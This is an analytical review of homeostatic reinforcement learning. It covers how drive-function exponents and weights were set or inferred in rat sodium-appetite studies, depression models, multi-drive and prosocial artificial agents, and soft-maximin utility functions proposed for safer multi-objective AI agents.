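Duriez and colleagues inferred six quantities: the setpoint, the learning rate, β, the sodium gained per drink, the sodium lost between trials and the effort cost of drinking. They found plausible ranges by hand, then ran many simulations to see which values reproduced a single observed number, the rats' preference for potassium, which made up a tenth of what they drank. They did not infer the exponents n and m.

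One number cannot determine six parameters. Even unlimited choice data cannot distinguish some parameter combinations, because they differ only in units. For example, if n/m = 4/3, doubling every sodium quantity, including the starting level, makes the drive 2.52 times as large. If the effort cost is also multiplied by 2.52 and β is divided by 2.52, the simulated rat makes the same choices. The setpoint in the published simulations was 212 in arbitrary units, so it cannot be compared with a real rat's setpoint until someone ties those units to a measured amount of sodium.

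A ten-minute test could also make the setpoint look lower than it is, because salt-hungry rats may stop drinking when their stomachs are stretched, before they have made up their deficit. Duriez and colleagues point to evidence that dehydrated rats do this after five to eight minutes.

#### Predicting dopamine without refitting

The stronger part of the study is a prediction about dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain. Many neuroscientists think short bursts of dopamine carry the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Duriez and colleagues compared this error in their simulated rats with measured dopamine, without refitting the model.

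Like the real rats, the simulated rats responded to sodium and lithium but not to potassium. The drive function contributes little to this agreement, because the model assumes the same taste estimate for sodium and lithium, and potassium does not affect the sodium level.

The other comparison used ten squirts of salt solution into the mouths of depleted rats. Dopamine responses were larger for the first five than for the last five, and the simulation showed a similar drop. Duriez and colleagues found no significant difference between the two drops, but with only five or six animals, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

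A drop like this can come from curvature, because relief is worth less as the deficit shrinks, or from learning, because an expected reward causes a smaller prediction error. With n/m = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the last five responses average 59 per cent of the first five. With n/m = 2, a deficit of 15 squirts and no learning, they average 60 per cent.

Learning probably accounts for nearly all of the result in the published simulation. The rats began at a sodium level of 2, and each squirt added 0.38. If the setpoint was again about 212, ten squirts closed less than 2 per cent of the deficit, so almost any curvature in the drive function would have given the same result.

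Comparing how rats with different deficits respond to their first squirt would be more informative, because they have not yet learned what to expect in the experiment. Doubling the deficit should double the response to a small squirt if n/m is 2, raise it by about 26 per cent if n/m is 4/3, and leave it unchanged if n/m is 1.

Duriez and colleagues also made predictions that nobody had yet tested. Depleted rats with access only to lithium should learn that it doesn't help and stop drinking it. Rats with both sodium and lithium should come to expect only about half of sodium's true benefit from its taste. Testing these predictions would show how rats learn about taste but reveal little about the exponents. Duriez and colleagues call measuring the drive function from behaviour a "key challenge".

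#### Salt and water together

Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, had already applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to sodium appetite. According to the editorial *Circuit, molecular, and developmental mechanisms in decision-making behavior*, their simulations reproduced how animals approach salt when they lack it and avoid it when they do not. The simulations also reproduced a finding that had puzzled drive-reduction theorists, that sodium delivered directly into the stomach does not change how much sodium an animal then consumes. Duriez and colleagues add that the model matched choices between sodium and water in two-bottle tests.

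In their review of the theory, Yoshida and colleagues name this model as a successful account of competition between needs, alongside a 2025 study by Ozawa and colleagues, *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system depending on internal water and sodium balance*. Reproducing competition is a success for the theory, but it restricts the exponents only to m above 1. Settling on a specific value would require knowing the size of the effect.

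### When the parameters belong to a patient

Depression reduces some people's appetite and increases others'. In *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) asked whether differences in interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, could explain this. They multiplied the deviation from the setpoint by a factor η. A value below 1 represents a person who underestimates their hunger, and a value above 1 represents a person who overestimates it.

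The simulated person began at an energy level of 100 with a setpoint of 200, and could eat or do nothing. Low η reduced the reward for eating, so the person took longer to learn to eat and spent longer in deficit. High η increased the reward, and the person recovered quickly. Uchida and colleagues compare these results with brain scans of depressed patients. Patients with reduced appetite had less activity in reward regions and in the insula, which is involved in interoception, while those with increased appetite had more.

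The study did not fit any of its parameters to patient data. It used n = 4 and m = 3 because earlier studies had, and varied η, β and the discount factor γ to see their effects. It therefore shows what a distorted drive function could do, but does not show that any patient has one.

Uchida and colleagues suggest that η may be related to the exponents, since exaggerating a deviation makes the drive steeper. For a single need, however, η multiplies the whole drive by a constant, so it acts like a weight rather than an exponent. A person with a high η would value food more at every level of hunger, whereas a person with a high n/m would value it especially when very hungry.

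Distinguishing η from β is harder. In this model every reward comes from the drive, so halving the drive halves all the learned values. Doubling β cancels this exactly and leaves every choice unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a patient feels hunger weakly or chooses more randomly.

Measuring the reward signal could help distinguish low η from low β. In the simulations, low η made the average reward for a meal smaller. Low β made it larger because the person was usually hungrier by the time they ate. That increase depends on the curvature and would disappear with n/m = 1.

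A further task was meant to reveal differences that don't show up in simple eating. The simulated person could eat small meals at the foot of a mountain or spend energy climbing to a large meal at the top. Low γ made them stay near the bottom. The article contradicts itself about high η. Its results section reports more time at the summit, but its discussion describes difficulty in obtaining distant rewards. The suggestion that exaggerated hunger and impatience both produce short-sighted eating therefore needs checking before anyone bases a treatment on it.

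Yoshida and colleagues summarise a broader proposal that Hall and colleagues (2024) make in *The computational structure of consummatory anhedonia*. Consummatory anhedonia is a loss of pleasure in a reward as it arrives, such as the taste of a meal. Hall and colleagues link some of it to distortions of the drive function, which may lead a person to avoid experiences that would otherwise be rewarding.

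Different distortions would call for different remedies. Suppose a person with n/m = 2 and a deficit of 4 eats 4 units, which normally gives a reward of 16. If the weight on hunger is halved, the reward is 8, so the meal is less enjoyable but still worth eating. If the person senses a deficit of only 1, the same meal seems to overshoot by 3 and the reward is −8. A shift of the setpoint by 3 units has the same effect. A clinician who recorded only that the patient ate little could not tell whether the weight, the sensed deficit or the setpoint had changed. Offering a very small portion would help, because it would not be unpleasant in any of these cases, but the patient would be expected to refuse a larger one only if the sensed deficit or the setpoint had changed.

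### Separating the two exponents

In the single-need models, drive depends only on the ratio n/m, so even a perfect experiment on sodium alone could not distinguish n = 4 and m = 3 from n = 8 and m = 6.

Adding another need distinguishes exponent pairs that have the same ratio n/m. Suppose a rat lacks salt and then becomes thirsty, until thirst contributes as much to the sum inside the root as the salt deficit does. The value of a small amount of salt is then multiplied by 2^(1/m−1). With n/m fixed at 4/3, the value falls to 79 per cent of the original for n = 2 and m = 1.5, 63 per cent for n = 4 and m = 3, and 56 per cent for n = 8 and m = 6.

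Judging when two needs contribute equally requires the weights, but a researcher can estimate n and m without them. Once thirst is much greater than the salt deficit, each further doubling of thirst multiplies the value of salt by about 2^(n/m−n), whatever the weights are. This factor is 0.63 for n = 2 and m = 1.5 but only 0.16 for n = 4 and m = 3. A researcher who knew n/m from rats that lacked only salt could measure this factor and work out n and m.

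Salt and water are a poor pair for this experiment because strong salt solution makes a thirsty animal thirstier. A rat might refuse it for that reason alone, even if m were 1. Researchers would have to choose two needs that an animal can relieve separately, test several levels of each deficit, and measure a response, such as lever pressing or dopamine, that reflects how much a reward is worth. They would also have to train the animals first, so that changes in the response reflect the drive rather than learning.

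## Artificial agents whose drives were set by hand

The exponents in a rat's drive function are hard to measure, but anyone who builds an artificial agent with a drive function has to set them. Most of these researchers took their values from earlier work or chose a form that kept the mathematics simple, and then studied something else, such as how quickly the agent learned.

### A robot that adjusts its priorities

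Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, represented a robot's potentially conflicting goals as a set of drives. Their main addition was a mechanism that changes each drive's priority during the robot's lifetime. As Laurencon and colleagues describe it, the reward is a sum of the drives, each multiplied by its current priority, and hard-to-reach resources have a higher priority. On every move, the robot also receives a constant penalty for each drive whose resource it does not consume.

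Giving distant resources a higher priority partly offsets discounting. At γ = 0.9, a drink ten steps away keeps 35 per cent of its value, so a robot will choose an equally useful meal nearby instead. A priority of about 2.9 on water would make the two equally valuable. At γ = 0.99, the drink keeps 90 per cent of its value and a priority of 1.1 is enough. A designer who raises γ should therefore lower these priorities.

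The robot changes its own weights, but the designer still writes the rule for changing them. Difficulty of access is one possible basis for the rule. A rule based on how soon a deficit becomes fatal could rank the same resources differently.

### Equal weights and hidden priorities

Laurencon and colleagues rejected hand-set priorities in 2021, mainly for simplicity. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) added the biological objection that animals work out their own priorities rather than receiving them from outside. Both papers use only the Euclidean distance from the setpoints as the drive, so n = m = 2 and all weights are equal.

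The 2024 agent lives in a square enclosure with two resources at fixed places. It can walk, run, eat and sleep, and it has to rest when it is too tired. At the start it is given its drive function, but not the locations of the resources or how its body works. Its setpoints are 1 for the first resource and 2 for the second, and it begins with very little of either. In the 6,000-iteration run it had only just begun to reach the first setpoint. By 8,000 iterations it was also approaching the second, and by 14,000 its behaviour had levelled off, and it walked directly to whichever resource it needed.

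The setpoints introduce a priority that the formula doesn't show. If both resources fall to half their setpoints, the deviations are 0.5 and 1, so the second resource contributes four times as much to the sum inside the root. If the researchers had measured each level as a percentage of its setpoint, the two contributions would be equal. The agent still reached the first setpoint earlier, probably because it had about half as far to go.

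Euclidean distance also eliminates three effects that the 2021 paper describes, the deprivation effect, risk avoidance and loss sensitivity, if the agent has a single need and stays below its setpoint.

Laurencon and colleagues add a small constant ε inside the root of the Euclidean distance so that they can take derivatives at the setpoint, where the graph would otherwise have a sharp point and an undefined slope. For a single need, the drive becomes √(ε + x²), where x is the deviation from the setpoint. The drive rises roughly with the square of x while x is much smaller than √ε, and roughly in proportion to x when x is much larger. The constant therefore also slightly changes the agent's attitude to risk, making it cautious very close to its setpoint but leaving it almost indifferent to risk further away.

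#### Squared deviations and the reward scale

Yoshida and colleagues used squared deviations in their nutrition study. According to the 2024 paper by Laurencon and colleagues, Yoshida's group had earlier found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is expected, because a fixed reward per meal has no setpoint and gives the agent no reason to stop eating.

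Yoshida's agents can have another hand-set number, a scale β that multiplies every drive-reduction reward. In two of the tasks in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1 to the agent's energy. Eating a meal at a deficit of 0.5 lowers the squared deviation from 0.25 to 0.16, so the reward is 9, compared with 1 at a deficit of 0.1.

If all reward comes from the drive, changing β does not change which policy is best, although it may affect training. But if the reward also includes a fixed penalty for effort, β determines how hungry the agent must be before it makes the effort. Suppose the penalty for fetching a meal is 2. With β = 100, the trip is worthwhile once the deficit exceeds 0.15, and with β = 200, once it exceeds 0.1. β then weights all bodily needs together against everything else in the reward.

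### One learner for all needs or one for each

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave each need its own learner and resolved conflicts between the learners when the agent chose an action, instead of adding up deviations before the agent learned anything. They tried this because a designer may not know how important each need is, its importance may change, and it is unclear whether the brain converts all needs into a common currency.

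The agents were in a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. An agent could see the resource levels in the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Every internal level had a setpoint of 5, started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Each agent learned during a single life of 30,000 steps.

The first agent had one neural network that estimated the value of each action, meaning the discounted reward that would follow. Its drive used all four deviations, with n = 4 and m = 2. The second agent had four smaller networks, so both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. All four networks had the same input, but each received reward for only one need. The agent added the four networks' estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total.

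Dulberg and colleagues gave no reason for the exponents and did not vary them. They did vary the setpoints and the discount factor for the single learner. They found the best results at γ = 0.5 and used that value for both agents, which, if anything, favours the single learner.

Learning agents often need a period of random behaviour before they learn what works. Dulberg and colleagues varied the time over which the proportion of random actions fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. The single learner improved with a longer period, up to 10,000 steps. The agent with separate learners did as well as or better than the best single learners even when the period lasted only one step. They suggest that when an agent pursues one need, it also explores in ways that help it meet the others. For example, it may come across water while heading for food.

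A second test fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through training, so that no action could change it. The separate learners kept the other three levels steady. The single learner's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to various environments and again found that separate learners made the agent much better at satisfying its needs.

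#### The two agents have different drive functions

The 2022 comparison also changes the drive function. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for one need with deviation x is √(x⁴), or x². The four separate drives therefore add up to Σx², the sum of the squared deviations, which is the drive function with n = 2 and m = 1. The single learner instead minimises √(Σx⁴).

These functions can favour different actions. Suppose an agent has a food deficit of 4 and a water deficit of 3, and can take either one unit of food or two units of water. Eating leaves deficits of 3 and 3, and drinking leaves 4 and 1. The single learner's drive would be 12.7 after eating and 16.0 after drinking, so it eats. The separate drives would add up to 18 after eating and 17 after drinking, so the agent with separate drives drinks.

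Dulberg and colleagues score their agents by the plain sum of the deviations, which is a third drive function with n = m = 1. In this example, drinking gives the better score, 5 against 6. An exponent of 2 is closer to the scoring rule than an exponent of 4, so part of the separate learners' advantage may come from the exponents.

The exponents matter even more in the second test. A level fixed at 20 is 15 above its setpoint and adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum inside the single learner's root. If the other needs are satisfied, reducing a food deficit from 3 to 2 gives the single learner a reward of 5. With the fixed level, the same meal gives it 0.14, while the separate food learner still gets 5.

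Since m = 2 shrinks the rewards for all three remaining needs by roughly the same factor, the best action should stay the same. But the network must distinguish values that differ far less than those it learned from, and small errors in its estimates can hide the difference. The level of 20 is also an input neither agent has seen before, so the exponents may not fully explain the result. Dulberg and colleagues could separate the two causes by training a single learner on the sum of squares, since its total drive would then match that of the separate learners exactly.

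### Whether separate learners remove the weighting

When each need has its own learner and the agent adds up their action values, the scale of those values determines each need's weight. Suppose one learner regulates a robot's temperature and another its battery charge, both with squared deviations. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every temperature deviation by 1.8 and every temperature reward by 3.24. The temperature learner's action values grow by the same factor as its rewards, so temperature counts for more than three times as much in the sum.

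The experiment by Dulberg and colleagues could not reveal this problem because all four needs had the same starting level, setpoint and rate of loss. Equal scales were the natural choice for those needs, but temperature and charge have no natural common scale.

Using separate learners also removes some effects of the two exponents. With one need per learner, only the ratio n/m matters, and the sum of the drives becomes Σ x_i^(n/m). Keramati and Gutkin's n = 4 and m = 3 would become an exponent of 4/3. With deficits of 3 in food and 2 in water, a small bite is worth 3.4 sips to a single learner that handles both needs but only 1.14 sips to the agent made of separate learners, so that agent hardly favors the larger deficit. Its needs also no longer inhibit each other, because no root is taken of the combined sum.

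Adding action values can also make an agent stand still when it could collect a resource. In the usual form of this learning method, each learner's values are calculated as if it will choose all later actions itself, although all the learners share one body. Suppose food, water and salt lie one step to the left, to the right and straight ahead, and reaching each gives a single reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, stepping left is worth 10 to the food learner and 8.1 to each of the others, whose values are calculated as if the agent will turn back at once. The total is 26.2. Standing still is worth 9 to each learner, a total of 27, because each value is calculated as if the agent will reach that learner's resource on the next step. The agent therefore stands still and collects nothing. The agents in the 2022 experiment had no action for standing still, and at γ = 0.5 the expected later rewards count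 for less.

A designer could avoid scales by giving each learner one vote, but three learners with mild needs could then outvote one whose need was about to kill the agent. Dulberg and colleagues also mention using a separate learning agent to continually change the drives' weights. That agent would need its own reward, and defining that reward would require comparing the needs.

In some models, the weights are explicit. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* models people in a task with hidden monetary rewards. One learner estimates action values for novelty, another estimates them for money, and the model takes a weighted sum of the two. Readers can see that someone chose the weights or fitted them to data, though this doesn't make the weights easier to choose.

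### Changing the weights after training

Most of these agents would need retraining if their designer decided that water mattered more. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that avoids this by learning a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or salt. When choosing, it multiplies each value by a motivational weight and adds the results. The weights change with the animal's needs, so the animal can immediately value a place differently without visiting it again.

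The model assumes that the agent already knows its motivational weights. *Reward Bases* suggests that the brain might set each one in proportion to the difference between the setpoint and the current level. The weight on salt would then be positive in a salt-depleted animal and negative in one with too much salt.

When m = 1, making the weights proportional to the deficits is equivalent to choosing n = 2, because the marginal value of relief is proportional to w_i x_i^(n−1). Suppose an animal with a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 2 can take a path to 2 units of food or a path to 2.5 units of water, both after discounting. With weights of 3 and 2, food scores 6 and water scores 5. If the weights did not depend on the size of the deficits (n = 1), water would score higher, by 2.5 to 2. If they grew with the cube of the deficits (n = 4), food would score higher, by 54 to 20.

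The weights also describe the animal's needs only at the moment of choice. With a salt deficit of 1, the weight on salt is 1, so a portion of 4 units scores 4. But under the squared drive, that portion would overshoot the setpoint and give a reward of −8. The model works best when portions are small compared with the deficits, or when the agent can recalculate the weights between mouthfuls.

*Reward Bases* also discusses giving each type of reward its own discount factor, because people discount money more slowly than food or water. The relative importance of two rewards would then depend on how long each took to reach. Doubling the delay to both food and money, for example, would make money more important relative to food, even if the motivational weights stayed the same.

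### When a partner's hunger enters the drive

The weights discussed so far set the relative importance of needs within one body, but the same formula can include another agent's needs. Yoshida and Man (2024) asked in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* when an agent that cares about its own homeostasis will help another. They expanded the study a year later in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

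The simplest task is based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which two monkeys sit on either side of a mesh and only one has food. In the simulation, each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent that gets no food becomes hungry with probability 0.1 at each step, and a hungry one stays hungry until it gets food. The agent with the food, here called the owner, can eat it or pass it to its partner, and whichever agent gets the food is then fed. An episode ends when either agent has been hungry for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

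Yoshida and Man defined the owner's drive as

D = D_owner + w D_partner

and compared four kinds of owner, with 20 runs of each:

- an owner with no coupling (w = 0) that could not perceive its partner's state
- an owner with no coupling that could perceive it
- an owner with w = 0.5 that could not perceive it
- an owner with w = 0.5 that could perceive it

Without coupling, the owner rarely passed food, and perceiving its partner's hunger made no difference. With coupling, the owner kept both agents fed, and the episodes lasted much longer. If it could not perceive its partner's state, it passed food often, apparently more than its partner needed, whereas an owner that could perceive it was more likely to pass food when its partner was hungry.

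Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two tasks with continuous energy levels and squared deviations. In the first, the owner had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the second, two agents moved around a field. Either could become immobile after an accident or from lack of energy, and the other could revive it with food. Agents again helped their partners only with coupling.

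#### Why perceiving hunger was not enough

Drive-reduction reward gives a selfish owner no reason to prevent its partner's starvation, even though that starvation ends the episode. When an episode ends, the owner's total discounted reward is the same as if its drive had stayed at its last value forever, so an owner that is well fed when its partner starves loses no reward.

In the field task, a selfish agent even has a small reason not to help. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, and each agent then has a 0.0005 probability of an accident per step, so an agent that leaves its partner immobile is safe until the episode ends. It might help in the hope of being helped later, but if it revives its partner, its own next accident is on average about 2,000 steps away. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a reward that far ahead is worth practically nothing.

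These results support Yoshida and Man's conclusion for agents with this reward, but perception might be enough under a different one. For example, if the owner received a small bonus for each step of the episode, it could learn to feed its partner for entirely selfish reasons.

#### How large the coupling has to be

Neither paper derives the values of w at which an owner would share, but the feeding task is simple enough that I can calculate them below.

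In this task, an agent's drive in a given state is −ln P, where P expresses how desirable that state is. Yoshida and Man set P to 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. The drive is therefore 0.05 when the agent is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry, so hunger raises the drive by 2.94.

Suppose the owner is fed, its partner is hungry, and the owner looks one step ahead. Passing the food removes 2.94w from the owner's drive, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner becomes hungry, which adds 0.294 on average, so the owner passes the food if w is greater than 0.1. If both are hungry, eating removes 2.94 and passing removes 2.94w, so the owner feeds its partner first only if w is greater than 1.

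| Owner | Partner | Owner passes food if |
|---|---|---|
| fed | hungry | w > 0.1 |
| fed | fed | w > 1 |
| hungry | hungry | w > 1 |
| hungry | fed | w > 10 |

The 2.94 cancels in every row, so the desirability values 0.95 and 0.05 have no effect on these thresholds, which depend only on w and the probability of becoming hungry. If that probability were 0.3, a fed owner would need a w above 0.3 to feed a hungry partner.

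At w = 0.5, the owner helps when it can spare the food but feeds itself first when both are hungry. It makes the same choices at any w between 0.1 and 1. Planning ahead lowers the bottom of this range, because one meal keeps the partner fed for ten steps on average. With γ = 0.99, an owner that considers all later steps passes food to a hungry partner once w exceeds about 0.011. The thresholds of 1 do not change, because at w = 1 both agents count equally.

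An owner that can perceive its partner's state therefore has the same best policy at w = 0.05 as at w = 0.5. The value of w matters much more for an owner that cannot, because it has to decide how often to pass food without knowing whether its partner needs it. Judged by the long-run average, its best schedule is to pass food on every second step at w = 0.5, every third step at w = 0.2 and every eighth step at w = 0.05. The result for w = 0.5 fits the frequent passing that Yoshida and Man observed, but they used only that value in the coupled conditions, so they did not test whether passing became rarer at lower values.

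#### Coupling, exponents and misread emotions

In the tasks with continuous energy levels, the effect of w also depends on the exponent. If a small portion of food is equally easy to eat or pass on, the owner should give it away when w times the partner's marginal value of relief exceeds its own. With w = 0.5 and squared deviations, this happens when the partner's deficit is more than twice the owner's. With fourth powers, the threshold falls to 1.26 times the owner's deficit. With first powers, the owner would always feed itself first as long as it had any deficit. A designer who copied w = 0.5 to an agent with a different exponent could get a much more generous or more selfish agent.

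The five-square task seldom forces such a choice. Each meal replaces the energy an agent uses in about 33 steps. The owner needs two steps to collect and eat a meal, and ten to collect another, carry it to the partner and walk back, so it can feed both agents in 12 of every 33 steps. If energy fell by more than 0.0083 per step instead of 0.003, the owner would not have time to replace all the energy both agents lost, and w would determine which of them got too little food.

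Yoshida and Man also tried replacing the partner's true energy level with the owner's estimate of it. In this version, a fixed network turns each agent's energy level into an emotional expression of five numbers. The owner learns to decode its own energy level from its own expression, then applies the same decoder to its partner's expression. This works because both agents express their states in the same way.

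In the five-square task with trained decoders, episodes averaged 2,625 and 2,812 steps in two versions of the setup where coupled owners also used the partner's state or expression as an input. Episodes averaged 2,147 steps with coupling alone and only about 350 without coupling. A partner that started at its setpoint and never ate would leave the permitted energy range after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled owners probably gave their partners almost no food.

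A decoder can also change the coupling while w stays the same. If it reads every energy deviation as half its true size, the partner's squared deviation shrinks to a quarter, and a w of 0.5 acts like 0.125. The owner then puts its partner first only when the partner's deficit is more than eight times its own. Episodes with untrained decoders still lasted 1,125 to 1,628 steps on average, which Yoshida and Man had not expected and did not fully explain. Measuring the coupling that these random decoders produced would help.

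### Which parameters researchers varied

The table covers the six papers whose drive functions and experiments can be compared directly. Konidaris and Barto's robot changes its priorities by adapting its weights as it runs, but this does not test how sensitive its behaviour is to those weights.

| Agents | Exponents | Weights | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurencon and colleagues, 2021 | n = m = 2 | equal | no parameter of the drive |
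| Laurencon and colleagues, 2024 | n = m = 2 | equal | length of the run |
| Dulberg and colleagues, 2022 | n = 4, m = 2 | equal | setpoints, discount factor, exploration, number of learners |
| Yoshida and colleagues, nutrition study | n = 2, m = 1 | 1:1 to 16:1 | weights, metabolism, composition of food |
| Yoshida and Man, 2024 | squared deviations in two tasks | w = 0 or 0.5 | coupling, perception of the partner |
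| *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, 2025 | squared deviations in two tasks | w = 0 or 0.5 | coupling, perception of the partner, decoder |

None of the six papers varied an exponent, and only the nutrition study tested a range of weights. The two papers on coupling compared results with and without it, which shows that w matters but not how much coupling is needed.

Researchers have practical reasons not to test many exponents and weights. A full set of runs for every combination would take a lot of compute when the agent has to learn to walk, and researchers comparing two learning methods have good reason to hold the drive function fixed. But the simplest feeding task has only four combinations of hunger and two actions, and each owner trains for only 25,000 steps, so Yoshida and Man could have repeated it at ten values of w with little extra compute.

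## Utility shapes proposed to make AI agents safer

Some AI safety researchers propose curved utility functions because they worry about agents that maximise one quantity without limit, as in the thought experiment of an AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They suggest giving an agent several objectives, each with diminishing returns, and penalising losses on any objective more steeply as they grow. Such an agent should have little reason to ruin one objective for an extreme result on another.

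### How diminishing returns restrain an agent

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two objectives, and each hour adds one unit to the objective it works on. If it maximizes a linear sum with weights of 1.1 and 1, it spends all ten hours on the first objective, just as a linear drive puts the more heavily weighted need first. If x units are worth ln(x + 1) instead of x, an agent with the same weights spends 5.3 hours on the first and 4.7 on the second. With weights of 2 and 1, it spends 7 hours on the first and 3 on the second.

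The logarithm makes neglect less likely but doesn't rule it out. Once the first objective has 11 times the weight of the second, it gets all ten hours again.

A drive function with n above 1 and m = 1 also gives diminishing returns as a deficit shrinks, because the drive with its sign reversed is a concave utility. Homeostasis and diminishing returns differ above the setpoint. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) assigns homeostasis to bounded biological goals, where too much is harmful, and diminishing returns to unbounded instrumental goals. For example, too much salt harms the body, while more money is always useful to an investor, even if each addition matters less.

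### Soft maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst-served objective does best. It protects every objective, but a tiny improvement in the worst one outweighs any gain elsewhere. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a compromise between maximin and a linear sum. They transform each objective's value x with a concave function f and add up the results. They tested four functions:

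- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) is ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses.
- ELA (exponential loss aversion) is 1 − e^(−x) everywhere, so no gain is ever worth more than 1.
- LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) is 1 − e^(−x) + x, so gains keep at least their linear value.
- SEBA (squared error based alignment) is x for performance objectives and −x² for alignment objectives, which measure harm or distance from a target and never rise above zero.

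SEBA's alignment term is the squared drive (n = 2, m = 1) with its sign reversed.

The table shows how much an agent has to gain on one objective to accept a loss on another, if both start at zero. For SEBA, the loss is on an alignment objective and the gain is on a performance objective.

| Function | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SEBA | 1 | 4 | 9 |
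| LELA | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| SFELLA | 4.6 | 594 | 194 million |
| ELA | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

These figures depend heavily on the units. If a designer measures both objectives in units ten times as large, a loss of 3 becomes a loss of 0.3, and a gain of 4.2 old units offsets it under SFELLA, instead of 194 million. Smith and colleagues had included a scaling factor for each objective in a workshop version of the study, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), but left every factor at 1. They designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, and acknowledge that values in their test environments vary much more widely.

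Some smooth versions of maximin have an explicit parameter for steepness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum as an average of the objectives' values J, with each value weighted by e^(αJ). Reversing the sign of the exponent gives a soft minimum. Suppose one policy scores 4 on each of two objectives and another scores 2 and 10. With α = 0.1, the soft minimum is 4 for the balanced policy and 4.5 for the unbalanced one, so the agent chooses the unbalanced policy. With α = 1, the soft minimums are 4 and 2.0, so it chooses the balanced policy.

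The transform in the 2022 study, whose title includes "risk averse", discourages an agent from sacrificing one objective for another but does not stop it from gambling with any one of them. Smith and colleagues apply the transform to the average total reward that the agent expects on each objective. A certain result of 0 and a coin toss between +3 and −3 both average 0, so a SFELLA agent is indifferent between them. If the study applied the transform to each outcome before averaging, the coin toss would score −8.8.

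### Tests against a threshold

Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a thresholded lexicographic ordering from earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues. A lexicographic ordering ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. Here the agent first tries to raise its alignment value to a threshold, and it considers performance only when choosing between actions that do equally well against that threshold.

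The comparison used four small grid worlds, also from Vamplew and colleagues. In the two Bottles worlds, an agent delivers bottles along a row of five squares and has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on a square if it carries two at once. Dropped bottles break in one world but not in the other. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. In Doors, the agent can take a ten-move detour, go through two doors in six moves and leave them open, or go through in eight moves and close them behind it.

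The agent receives a performance reward for finishing quickly and an alignment reward that registers side effects such as an open door. The researchers score it on a third measure, hidden from the agent, which deducts points for damage left at the end. The scores below are averages over 100 repetitions, taken after 5,000 training episodes. For the last two rows, the researchers multiplied the alignment reward.

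| Agent | Breakable Bottles | Unbreakable Bottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 40.0 |
| SFELLA | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 4.4 |
| Linear sum | 27.4 | 43.7 | 25.0 | −4.0 |
| SFELLA, alignment × 10 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 40.0 |
| Linear sum, alignment × 100 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 40.0 |

At the original scale, SFELLA matched the threshold in three of the four worlds and clearly beat the linear sum in three. But a linear sum with a weight of 100 on alignment did as well as SFELLA and the threshold in all four. These results show that an agent needs enough weight on side effects, but they don't show that it needs curvature. An episode ends after two deliveries or when the agent reaches the goal, so the performance reward never exceeds about 50, and a large enough weight on alignment can always outweigh it. Diminishing returns should matter more where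 the performance reward could grow without limit.

The runs that multiplied the performance reward by 100 provide better evidence for curvature. SFELLA still scored 36 in Breakable Bottles and 43 in Doors because the logarithm compressed the inflated reward, while the linear sum scored 16 and 25. However, SFELLA's score in Unbreakable Bottles fell to 33, and the threshold agent kept its original scores in every world. Dividing the alignment reward by 100 lowered all three agents' scores, and in Breakable Bottles SFELLA did worst, with 7 points against 17 for the threshold agent and 26 for the linear sum. Smith and colleagues had predicted that SFELLA would have its greatest advantage when scales changed, but they report that it did not.

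SFELLA's clearer advantage over the threshold was in learning. Its average score during training in Breakable Bottles was 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the threshold agent. A threshold agent carrying two bottles could become stuck, because every way of finishing the delivery risked a breakage and the agent ignored performance until alignment was safe. To check that gradual feedback made the difference, the researchers rounded SFELLA's performance values to the nearest 100, and its score fell to about −40. However, the rounding steps had not been tuned to these worlds, as the threshold had.

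SEBA did slightly worse than the linear sum in Breakable Bottles at the original scale. Smith and colleagues found that the environments rewarded changes in the alignment measure. These changes are positive when the agent repairs damage, so SEBA's squared function penalized repairs as if they were damage. A designer who copies a squared penalty needs to check whether its input is a deviation or a change in that deviation.

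### Rolf's need systems and the attraction of gold

In 2020, Rolf proposed MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), an exponential function for agents with several needs. Its value for each objective is −e^(−x), which differs from ELA only by a constant, so the two lead to the same choices. Its only free parameter is the scale of x.

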